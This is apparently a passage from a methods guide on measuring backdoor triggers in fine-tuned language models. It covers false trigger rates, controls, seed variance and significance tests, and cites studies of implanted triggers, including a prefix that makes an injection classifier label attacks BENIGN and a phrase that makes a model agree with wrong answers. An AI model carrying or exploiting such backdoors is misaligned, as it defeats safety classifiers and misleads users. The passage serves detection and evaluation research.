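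Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Inherited or Learned?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to begin its answer with a fixed refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", whenever the string tq followed the instruction. The refusal appeared in 99.5% of answers with tq and 0.3% without it. It still appeared in 99.0% when they replaced tq with other two-letter strings, such as zx and wz, so the model had learned to respond to almost any stray pair of letters.

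### Selectivity and the false trigger rate

Let $g(x,z)$ be the question $x$ with the string $z$ added in a set position, and let $E$ be the event that the answer contains the marker. With the trigger $t$ and six untrained control strings $c_1,\dots,c_6$, Sumit and colleagues define

$$A=\mathbb{E}_x P(E\mid g(x,t)),\qquad C_j=\mathbb{E}_x P(E\mid g(x,c_j)),\qquad S=A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j$$

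$A$ is the emission rate with the trigger, and $S$ is the *selectivity*. Each $C_j$ is a *false trigger rate*, the emission rate with a string that should not set the marker off. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2021, used fragments of a multi-token trigger as the false triggers, which tests whether part of the trigger is enough to set the marker off. Sumit and colleagues used unrelated strings, which tests whether any unusual string will do so. A false trigger rate therefore means little without the list of strings tested.

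Sumit and colleagues studied selectivity in *distillation*, where developers train a small student model on a larger teacher's answers. They put tq in 5% of the students' prompts. Each model then answered each of 120 new instructions eight times with tq, eight times with each of the six controls, and eight times with nothing added. The table shows averages over three training seeds.

| Model | With tq | With controls | Nothing added | Selectivity |
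|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen student | 95.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% | 51.3 points |
| Llama teacher | 100.0% | 70.6% | 0.1% | 29.4 points |
| Llama student | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 91.0 points |
| Gemma teacher | 99.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 86.6 points |
| Gemma student | 97.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% | 80.5 points |

A reader who saw only the first and third columns of rates would think all six rows showed a well-learned trigger, but the control rates range from 6% to 99%. A student's selectivity also can't be inferred from its teacher's, since selectivity rose sharply from teacher to student in two families and fell slightly in the third.

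As with narrowness, a selectivity near zero can also mean that the model hardly learned the behaviour. In another arm of the study, where tq appeared at a random place in each instruction, the Qwen students gave the refusal in only 16% of answers with tq and 19% with the controls, a selectivity of −2.6 points.

These results should carry over to markers better than most backdoor research, because Sumit and colleagues counted one exact sentence and no one had to judge what counts as a refusal. The main doubt is that chat models already refuse some requests, and an odd string might make them more likely to refuse even without the training. Students whose training prompts never contained tq gave the exact refusal in under 3% of answers, with or without an added string, so this tendency can't explain much of the students' response to the controls. A model might still give a familiar reply to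 new strings more readily than it would give [KVX].

### A graded set of controls

A test that uses only strings unrelated to the trigger is easy to pass. A fuller test also includes strings increasingly similar to the trigger, up to ones that differ from it in one respect.

Suppose the invented team repeats recipe A with a trigger phrase instead of the librarian prompt. The model learns to write [KVX] when a question ends in "quiet harbour", and the team tests nine endings, collecting 2,000 answers for each.

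| Ending | Relation to the trigger | Answers with [KVX] | What a high rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet harbour | The trigger | 96% | The model learned the marker |
| (none) | Plain question | 0% | The marker appears everywhere |
| many thanks | Unrelated phrase | 1% | Any added phrase is enough |
| vek tolun | Random strings | 3% | Any unusual ending is enough |
| calm port | Paraphrase | 4% | The model responds to the meaning |
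| stone harbour | Same second word | 8% | "harbour" is enough |
| quiet garden | Same first word | 74% | "quiet" is enough |
| QUIET HARBOUR | Different case | 35% | Capitals make little difference |
| quietharbour | Different spacing | 41% | The space makes little difference |

The word "quiet" seems to be the main trigger for the marker. If the team had tested only the unrelated phrase, the random strings and the paraphrase, it would have reported a selectivity of 93 points and missed this. Selectivity over all seven controls is 72 points, but that still doesn't show that one control sets off the marker three times out of four, so the rate for each string is more useful than the average.

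The rate on plain questions may be 0% only because none of the 50 questions contains "quiet". The team should add questions such as "Where can I find a quiet café?", because if the marker appears in the answers, it would also appear in ordinary use.

Real averages hide similar differences between controls. One Llama teacher gave the refusal on only 4% of inputs ending in qv, although every Llama teacher with an appended trigger averaged at least 39% across the six controls. A team that had tested only the qv control would have called that model highly selective.

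### Why controls must match in tokens and position

A control should differ from the trigger only in the respect under test. If it is also longer, or sits somewhere else in the prompt, a low rate has more than one possible explanation.

Strings with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. Sumit and colleagues' strings all have two letters, but the tokenizers split some of them into two tokens.

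| Tokenizer | tq | zx | qv | vk | jx | wz | zq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

So only three of the six controls match tq's token count in Qwen and Llama, and four match it in Gemma. For the Llama teachers with an appended trigger, selectivity is 20.6 points against the one-token controls and 38.2 against the two-token controls. For the Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger, it is higher against the one-token controls, at 53.5 points compared with 36.4. Sumit and colleagues conclude that token count has no consistent effect, which seems right for these strings. But with three strings in each group, the experiment can't separate the effect of token count from quirks of individual strings, and the choice of controls changed selectivity by more than 17 points in both cases. In the invented experiment,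 "QUIET HARBOUR" probably splits into more tokens than the lower-case phrase, so its 35% may not be due to the capitals themselves.

Putting the trigger and the controls in different positions can distort selectivity much more. In a separate test, Sumit and colleagues tried tq and the controls in two positions, inside the instruction and at its end. The Qwen teachers that had learned tq as an ending produced the marker 97.4% of the time with tq at the end and about 91% of the time with the controls there, a selectivity of 6 points. Inside the instruction, both rates were about 10%. A team that put the trigger at the end and the controls in the middle would therefore have measured a selectivity of about 87 points for models that barely distinguish tq from other strings.

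Testing the trigger itself in several positions is also worthwhile, because its position may be part of what the model learned. The Gemma teachers that had learned tq as an ending also refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of inputs with tq inside the instruction, across three seeds. Their students refused on only 10% to 14% of such inputs, but on 85% to 88% when tq came at the end. Testing only the interior position would have made the students seem nearly free of the behaviour.

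The formatting around the string matters too. The position test used one common format that didn't match the format in training. With tq at the end, the students' rate was 10 to 12 points lower than in the main test in all three families.

### Controls for a phrase

Sumit and colleagues also trained Qwen models on a whole sentence, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." Their controls were six other sentences in the same position. Three were about outside circumstances, such as the weather during a trip, and three were about the reply, such as a request to be concise. The rates for the two groups can be calculated from the selectivities they report.

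| Added sentence | Teacher rate | Teacher selectivity | Student rate | Student selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 99.8% | | 96.0% | |
| Outside circumstances | 82.7% | 17.1 points | 85.3% | 10.7 points |
| The reply | 7.1% | 92.7 points | 26.8% | 69.2 points |

The teacher is either very selective or hardly selective, depending on the group, so its average selectivity of 54.9 points doesn't describe either case.

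The opening word can't be the explanation, because all seven sentences begin with "Please". The teacher may have learned to respond to remarks that are irrelevant to the question, like one about the weather, but not to normal additions, like a request for a concise answer. Shared wording could also explain one of the sentences about circumstances, which has the same first five words as the trigger. Testing a sentence about regulation in entirely different words, and an irrelevant remark that doesn't begin with "Please", would help to separate meaning from wording.

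### Does the model match a token or a word?

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used a much more varied set of controls. The models were classifiers that label a prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. The adapters taught them to answer BENIGN whenever the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards). Lelle put about forty different prefixes before test prompts whose correct label was INJECTION and counted how often the model answered BENIGN. The rates below are for one Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapter and two Llama 3.2 1B adapters, all trained with the same number of trigger examples.

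| Prefix | Qwen | Llama, seed 2 | Llama, seed 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| The trigger with changed case, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 74% | 69% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 26% | 21% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 20% | 48% | 43% |
| Rare phrases | 3% | 22% | 19% |

The Qwen model seems to have learned to treat "RFC" as the trigger. It produced the marker almost as often for other RFCs as for the actual trigger, and far less often for citations of the same form that named another standard.

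The Llama models had the same training data but responded more to other standards than to other RFCs. Lelle found that the first letters of the prefix explained the responses better. The models answered BENIGN for 90% and 84% of prompts whose prefix began with "per", compared with 10% and 6% for the rest, ratios of 9 and 14. In a third run the ratio was only about 2.6, but the trigger itself worked less than a third of the time in that run.

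Lelle concludes that the models match the token "per" and not the word. One of the five rare phrases begins with "perfunctory", which Llama's tokenizer splits into pieces starting with that token. This phrase set off the marker 90% and 85% of the time. The other four had almost no effect, so the group averages of 22% and 19% come mostly from this one phrase. The trigger in capitals, which begins with a different token, set off the marker only 8% and 5% of the time.

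The 16 prefixes are good evidence that "per" matters. The evidence that the token triggers the marker, rather than the word, is one phrase and one capitalised prefix, and that prefix also had "section" in capitals. A better test would compare words that the tokenizer splits after "per" with words such as "person", which begin with the same letters but are probably single tokens. If only the split words triggered the marker, the token explanation would be much stronger.

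The response to capitals varied with the model and the trigger. Qwen models with more trigger examples responded to the RFC trigger in capitals every time. Another trigger was a sentence of ordinary words claiming an administrator's authority, and putting it in capitals cut one Qwen model's rate from 82% to 42%. Replacing one word of that sentence, or changing one character of the code at its end, lowered the rate only to 78%, and prefixes unrelated to the sentence had almost no effect. This model seems to have learned to respond to a combination of several words, which a test of the first word alone could have missed.

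It is less clear how far these numbers apply to a marker. Lelle's classifier has only two labels, so a prefix that makes the model less certain of the correct label can push it to the other, whereas uncertainty does not lead a model to write [KVX]. Uncertainty is an unlikely explanation for rates near 90%, because adapters trained on the same task without trigger examples almost never answered BENIGN to these prompts, but it could contribute to rates of 10% or 20%. A team can use the same method for a marker, but it would have to measure whether its own models respond to tokens, words or combinations.

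### Look-alikes and trained decoys

A model may treat strings very differently even when they look alike to a person. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary, taught the model to associate it with an unwanted trait, such as reckless sports advice, and removed the token before testing. They then checked whether text that a user can type would bring the trait back. This text included look-alikes of the token, such as the letter z, `<z>` and the same letter in other kinds of angle bracket.

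In the sports and finance tests, none of the 21 main prompts, including the look-alikes, raised the score for dangerous advice more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Skipping the step that gives the new token a meaning changed the result. If the token began as a copy of the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token itself in two of the three models. If it began as random numbers, the letter z alone brought the trait back in Qwen.

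This is a good reason to choose some near misses by their similarity inside the model and not only by eye. Africa and Holmes did this too, testing around 50 prompts for each model and task. They then generated fresh answers for every prompt that seemed to have an effect. Repeating the measurement matters with so many controls, because the highest of 50 rates will tend to be partly luck.

Their scores come from a language model that judges how dangerous an answer is, and some prompts can raise such a score without resembling the trigger. "Give a reckless answer" brought back part of the trait in one model, but it also directly asks for reckless advice. No ordinary phrase directly asks for [KVX], so a marker would show more clearly whether prompts that resemble the trigger also set off the trained behavior.

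Near misses can also appear in the training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained models to agree with a user's wrong answer after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The data also contained decoys that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by honest answers. The decoys were there to test a method that searches the model's weights for the trigger. A method that detected only that some prefixes were special might return a decoy.

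The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The word is part of the trigger, but it also appears in decoys with honest answers, so it may not set the behaviour off on its own. Khilar found that attack success stayed at 97% after restoring all the examined weights to their original values, and therefore treats the signal as a correlate of the trigger. Finding out which strings work still requires running the model on them.

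Training on decoys also changes what a false trigger rate means. If a model has seen "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers hundreds of times, a low rate on that phrase shows that the model learned those examples. It is much weaker evidence about how the model responds to "Marble ledger:", which it has never seen. A team that trains with decoys should therefore report the rates for those decoys separately and measure selectivity on strings absent from the training data.

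## Prompts, samples and training seeds: where the variation comes from

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same examples can produce two models that leak a marker at very different rates. In the invented experiment, each model gave 500 answers under the chef prompt, ten to each of the 50 questions. The table shows how many of each model's answers contained [KVX].

| Group | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total | Mean rate |
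|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 31 | 4 | 58 | 9 | 102 | 5.1% |
| Recipe B | 3 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 1.4% |
| No marker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Recipe A's four rates range from 0.8% to 11.6%, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If all four models had the same true rate of 5.1% and every answer were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 1.0 point:

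$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times 0.949}{500}}\approx 0.0098$$

A team that had trained only one model would have reported a rate below recipe B's average if that model was the second, and eight times that average if it was the third.

### Three sources of variation

A measured rate varies with the sampled answers, the choice of prompts and the training seed. Prompts and seeds can also interact, as when a model trained with one seed produces the string in response to a question but a model trained with another seed does not.

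Suppose $S$ runs of a recipe each answer the same $P$ prompts $K$ times. If the runs and prompts are random draws from all those the team might have used, the variance of the mean rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat e)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{SP}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{SPK}$$

The four values of $\sigma^2$ are called *variance components*. $K$ appears only in the last term, so drawing more answers to each prompt reduces only the sampling variance.

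Suppose, for example, that the components are 22, 100, 100 and 300 squared percentage points, in the order they appear in the formula. On a fixed set of 50 prompts, the results of single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, similar to recipe A's. The table shows the four terms and the standard error, which is the square root of their sum.

| Runs | Prompts | Samples | Answers | Run | Prompt | Run × prompt | Sampling | Standard error |
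|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 20,000 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.5 points |

Generating ten times as many answers hardly reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over 20 training runs and 100 prompts nearly halves it, though the team would have to train 16 more models.

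Published variance figures often leave out variation between training seeds. *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, divides the variance among test items, rewordings and runs, but its runs are repeated passes of one model over the test, so differences between them come from sampling.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt wordings and repeats as random draws, whose effects shrink as a team adds more of them. It treats the temperature and the scoring method as fixed choices, whose effects don't average out. A team that samples only at a temperature of 1 can't reduce the effect of that choice by collecting more answers, but it can test other temperatures and report how the rate changes.

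#### How much repeated sampling helps

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. For the median model, even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Repeating attempts helped little because a model's five attempts at a problem all passed or all failed about 80% of the time.

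Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is more favourable to repeated sampling. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if their results are not paired by question. Pairing them lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

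The two results are compatible. Comparing models on the same questions removes much of the variation in difficulty, so sampling accounts for a larger share of the rest. Zhou, Wen and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes repeated answers more alike. For a more open-ended task, thinking of uses for plastic bottles, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total variance to repeated sampling from one model with one prompt. A marker study needs its own estimate, which a pilot with two or three answers per prompt can provide.

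Greedy decoding removes the variance from sampling, but it may increase the variance between prompts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example of true-or-false questions whose chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns each chance into either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller recommends keeping the temperature unchanged and either averaging repeated answers or using the probabilities directly.

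#### Using the same prompts for both recipes

If a question raises the chef rate by the same number of points under both recipes, its effect cancels when the team subtracts one rate from the other. For two models that answer the same $n$ questions, Miller gives the general result:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}-\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on a question. The covariance is larger, and the error in the difference smaller, when the same questions tend to elicit the marker from both models.

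The effects of individual questions won't fully cancel between recipes A and B, because a question that adds 20 points to recipe A's rate probably adds fewer to recipe B's, which averages only 1.4%. Using the same questions for both recipes also doesn't reduce the variance between training runs.

### What 500 answers from one model can show

If the answers are independent and share one true rate, the number of answers with the marker follows a binomial distribution. A common approximate 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly when the marker is rare. For 4 marked answers in 500, the interval is 0.02% to 1.58%. For none in 500, it is 0% to 0%, even though the model may still write [KVX] at a low rate.

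An *exact* interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one, and its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. For recipe A, the interval is about 0.2% to 2.0% for the second run, which had 4 marked answers, and about 9% to 15% for the third, which had 58.

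When the count is zero, only the upper limit matters. The chance of seeing no markers in 500 independent answers is $(1-\pi)^{500}$, where $\pi$ is the true rate. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

$$\pi_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.6\%$$

The limit is approximately $3/n$, so the team would have to collect about 3,000 answers without a single marker to put it at 0.1%.

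#### Repeated answers to the same prompt

The 0.6% limit is valid for the 50 questions that the team used. It is too low as a limit for new questions of the same kind, because ten answers to one question tend to agree. The *within-prompt correlation* $\rho$ measures this agreement. It is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between prompts. With $K$ answers per prompt, the variance is larger than independent answers would give by a factor called the *design effect*:

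$$1+(K-1)\rho = 1+9\times 0.4 = 4.6$$

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.4 between answers to the same prompt, 500 answers are equivalent to about 500/4.6, or 109, independent ones. The upper limit for a zero count then rises from 0.6% to about 2.7%. The team can't estimate the correlation from a zero count, so it has to use a value from runs that did produce the marker. In the worst case, when each prompt either always or never produces the marker, the 500 answers count as 50 and the limit is 5.8%.

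Ignoring the correlation can also make an interval too wide. In the programming study by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, the median correlation between attempts at one problem was 0.744. Intervals calculated as if attempts were independent were about half as wide as needed for new problems. For the same 99 problems, they were about twice as wide as necessary, because they included lasting differences in difficulty as if these were chance variation. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

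The simplest correction is to calculate one rate per prompt and then the standard error from those 50 rates, as Miller recommends. Related prompts need a further correction. In a reading test called DROP, many questions refer to the same passage, and allowing for this tripled Miller's standard error. If the invented team had written its 50 questions by rewording ten originals, it would have little more information than ten questions provide.

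A *mixed-effects model*, which estimates several sources of variation together, can also handle related questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual form of this model assumes that correlations are equally strong in every group. Miller's formula doesn't make that assumption, so comparing the two results is a useful check.

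#### Which prompts bring out the marker

A table of counts per prompt can show patterns that the mean hides. Suppose recipe A's 102 chef markers came from these questions, each answered ten times by each model.

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I renew my library card? | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 20 |
| Can I borrow a magazine? | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| What is the fine for a late book? | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
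| Can I reserve a reading room? | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Where do I return a novel? | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| The other 45 questions | 10 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 36 |

Five questions, all about libraries, produced 66 of the 102 markers. The topic seems to be part of the trigger, even under the chef prompt. The mean rate of 5.1% is less informative, because it would be misleading both for a model with the chef prompt that is never asked about libraries and for one that is often asked about them.

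In a *leave-one-prompt-out* check, the team removes each question in turn and recalculates the result. Suppose recipe B produced four of its 28 markers on the library-card question. Without that question, recipe A's rate falls from 5.1% to 4.2% and recipe B's from 1.4% to 1.2%, so the difference falls from 3.7 points to 3.0. If removing any other question changes the difference by less than this, no single question accounts for it. But four other library questions remain, and removing all five cuts recipe A's rate to 2.0%, so the team should also repeat the check with each group of related questions removed.

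### Pseudoreplication

Suppose the team ignores the runs and simply compares 102 marked answers in 2,000 with 28 in 2,000. The usual test for two proportions uses their combined rate, 3.25%:

$$z=\frac{0.051-0.014}{\sqrt{0.0325\times0.9675\times\left(\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{2000}\right)}}\approx 6.6$$

If the answers were independent experiments on the two recipes, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance with probability about 4 in $10^{11}$. The team might then announce that recipe B almost certainly leaks less.

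Treating repeated measurements as independent experiments is called *pseudoreplication*. The team trained four models with each recipe, and asking those models more questions doesn't increase the number of training runs. The pooled test is good evidence that these four recipe A models leak more on average than these four recipe B models, at least on these questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the next four models trained with each recipe would differ in the same way.

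The same test can find a difference between two runs of recipe A. Comparing run 3, with 58 markers, and run 2, with 4, gives a $z$ of about 7.1, which is larger than the value for the two recipes. Both runs used the same recipe, so the difference must have come from the seed.

To compare recipes, the team can reduce each model to one rate and work with the eight rates. The difference is still 3.7 points, but its standard error is now

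$$\sqrt{\frac{4.93^2}{4}+\frac{0.75^2}{4}}\approx 2.5\text{ points}$$

The pooled test implied a standard error of 0.56 points. With the larger standard error, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.23, and a permutation test on the same rates gives 0.26. The 95% interval for the difference is about −4 to 11 points. Recipe B may well leak less, but four runs of each recipe are too few to establish that.

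Pseudoreplication also occurs inside a single model. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Heads in the same layer share inputs, so they aren't independent observations. Bayram compared heads that retrieve facts with the other heads and tested the difference by shuffling the labels within each layer. The standardised difference was almost the same in two models, 0.47 in LLaMA-2 and 0.50 in OLMo-2, but the p-values were 0.43 and 0.0001 respectively. The effect size calculated over all the heads therefore did not show whether the difference would be significant in a test that accounted for layers.

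### How much training seeds matter in practice

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues studied how ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two public instruction datasets, repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds, and saved a copy of the model after every pass through the data. They gave 440 unsafe requests to each of 150 of these copies and scored a copy's harmfulness as the share of requests it fulfilled.

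In the most extreme case, the score after four passes was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Sampling alone would typically produce a range of at most 4 or 5 points among five models, so the seed probably contributed. But Fraser and colleagues picked this 9-point gap as the largest of many, so it is a poor guide to the seed's usual effect. Fine-tuning on the public datasets made both open models more harmful in every case, so their main finding did not depend on the seed. Llama also scored higher on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but this effect was smaller, and the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a team with one seed could have found the opposite.

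Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and asked it to end each answer with a specific line, somewhat like a marker. Three runs that differed only in their seeds left out that line in 10%, 41% and 3% of answers, although all three reasoned in Greek. A team therefore can't assume that its marker is stable across seeds just because the models' accuracy or style is.

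Kirouane and Petrocheilos first compared training methods using one run of each, then found that changing only the seed moved their accuracy score by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. From the spread of the three runs, they estimate that detecting a 6.3-point difference with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. The same calculation for recipes A and B gives about 20 runs of each. This estimate is rough because four runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If recipe A's rates followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 2.8 to 18 points.

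#### Stable in training conditions, unstable elsewhere

Seeds can matter much more when a model is tested outside its training conditions. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports word error rates for a speech-recognition model trained six times, each with a different seed. The rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice.

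A marker may behave the same way. The recipe A models' rates under the chef prompt differ more than tenfold, even if all four models wrote [KVX] in 97% to 98% of their librarian answers. From the librarian answers alone, the team might conclude that one seed is enough, so it needs to measure the spread over seeds separately in each bystander context.

#### The same average from different answers

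Two runs can also have the same overall rate but differ on individual prompts. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from the language-understanding benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% and the standard deviation over seeds was below half a percentage point, but two runs still gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. Comparing only overall scores would miss this run-by-prompt variation.

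One of their examples can't be correct as printed. They report an average accuracy of 90.34% on MRPC, a paraphrase task, but say that two runs both answered only 52.33% of items correctly. If each run is right on about 90% of items, both must be right on at least 80%. The BoolQ figures are consistent with one another, so the general point doesn't depend on MRPC.

#### A data-size effect that disappeared

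In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement about an image from three. With their original seed, 42, the error rate fell from 4.9% after training on 2,000 examples to 3.5% after 2,600. The drop looked like a benefit of more data, so they repeated the training with three new seeds.

| Training examples | Seed 42 | Seed 13 | Seed 73 | Seed 101 | Mean of new seeds |
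|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.07% |

The apparent benefit of more data disappeared in the new runs. For each number of examples, these runs used the same set, so the training data could not explain why the results changed. The seed 42 run on 3,000 examples had restarted partway through, so it isn't strictly comparable. Hoque and Hossain acknowledge that three seeds can rule out only large effects, so more data could still help a little.

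They had calculated a confidence interval before repeating the training. With seed 42, increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 2,348 lowered the error by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0. The interval excluded zero, but it accounted only for the choice of test items. It applied to these two models on new items and couldn't be used to predict the difference between two newly trained models.

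### The Multi-Bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. The interval in Hoque and Hossain's study came from a bootstrap over test items. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) introduced the *Multi-Bootstrap* in *The MultiBERTs*. They wanted to separate conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it, so their method resamples both the training seeds and the test items.

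For the invented experiment, one round would work as follows:

1. Draw four recipe A runs with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for recipe B.
2. Draw 50 questions with replacement and use the same draw for both recipes, keeping the ten answers to each question together.
3. Calculate both mean rates from the selected runs and questions, and subtract.

After several thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the differences estimates the standard error. The share of rounds in which the difference has the opposite sign from the observed difference serves as a one-sided p-value. If each run of recipe B had started from the same model as a particular run of recipe A, the team would draw those two runs together, and any effect of the starting model would cancel in the difference, as a shared prompt effect does.

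Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch 25 times. In one test, they used altered text to weaken the model's association between gender and occupations, either by continuing to train existing models or by training new ones from scratch. The bias score, measured over 60 occupations, was 0.256 with continued training and 0.192 with training from scratch.

| What they resampled | p-value |
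|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have made the improvement look well established, but that test assumes that the 60 occupations are the only ones of interest. If they stand for occupations in general, the evidence is much weaker. Researchers running a marker study have to make the same choice about their prompts. They can treat the 50 questions as fixed if a product will never receive any others, but usually the questions stand for a much larger set.

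The Multi-Bootstrap is less reliable with only a few runs, because its mathematical justification assumes many seeds and many test items. If the invented team resamples only its runs, recipe A has the lower mean in about 3.6% of the equally likely ways to draw four runs of each recipe, while Welch's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.12 for the same rates. The bootstrap reuses only the four observed runs of each recipe, so it misses any unlucky seeds the team didn't draw, and it understates the variance between runs by a quarter on average. The method is much better suited to the 25 models that Sellam and colleagues had than to four.

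## Permutation tests across training seeds and prompt sets

Under the chef prompt, recipe A's four models produced 102 markers and recipe B's four produced 28. A *permutation test* measures how often a gap that large would arise if the two recipes were the same. The team keeps the eight counts, reassigns the labels "A" and "B" in every possible way, and finds the share of assignments with a gap at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't require the counts to follow a bell curve, which is useful when they are as uneven as recipe A's. The team can shuffle the labels of whole runs, questions or single answers, and the result depends on which it chooses.

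### Relabelling eight runs

To compare the recipes, the team shuffles whole runs:

1. Choose a statistic before looking at the results. Here it is recipe A's total count, which ranks the assignments in the same order as the difference in mean rates, because every run gave 500 answers and each recipe has four runs.
2. State the null hypothesis, which is that the recipe has no effect on the distribution of a run's count.
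3. List the assignments that would be equally likely under that hypothesis. There are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ ways to label four of the eight runs "A".
4. Recalculate the statistic for each assignment.
5. Count the assignments whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, including the real assignment, and divide by 70.

Nine of the 70 assignments give recipe A at least 102 markers. In each of the nine, recipe A gets the runs with 58 and 31 markers, which total 89, and two other runs that total at least 13. The one-sided p-value is 9/70, or 0.13. A two-sided test also counts gaps at least this large in the other direction, which gives 18/70, or 0.26.

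A different statistic gives a different p-value. If the team ranked the eight counts from 1 to 8 and added up recipe A's ranks, 12 of the 70 assignments would be at least as extreme, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.17. Either test is valid on its own, but it is not valid to run both and report the smaller p-value.

The comparison with the no-marker runs is much clearer. All four no-marker counts are zero, so only the real assignment gives recipe A all 102 markers. The p-value is 1/70 (0.014) one-sided and 2/70 (0.029) two-sided. Recipe B leaked much less but has the same p-values against the no-marker runs, because all four of its counts are also above zero.

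#### Exchangeability

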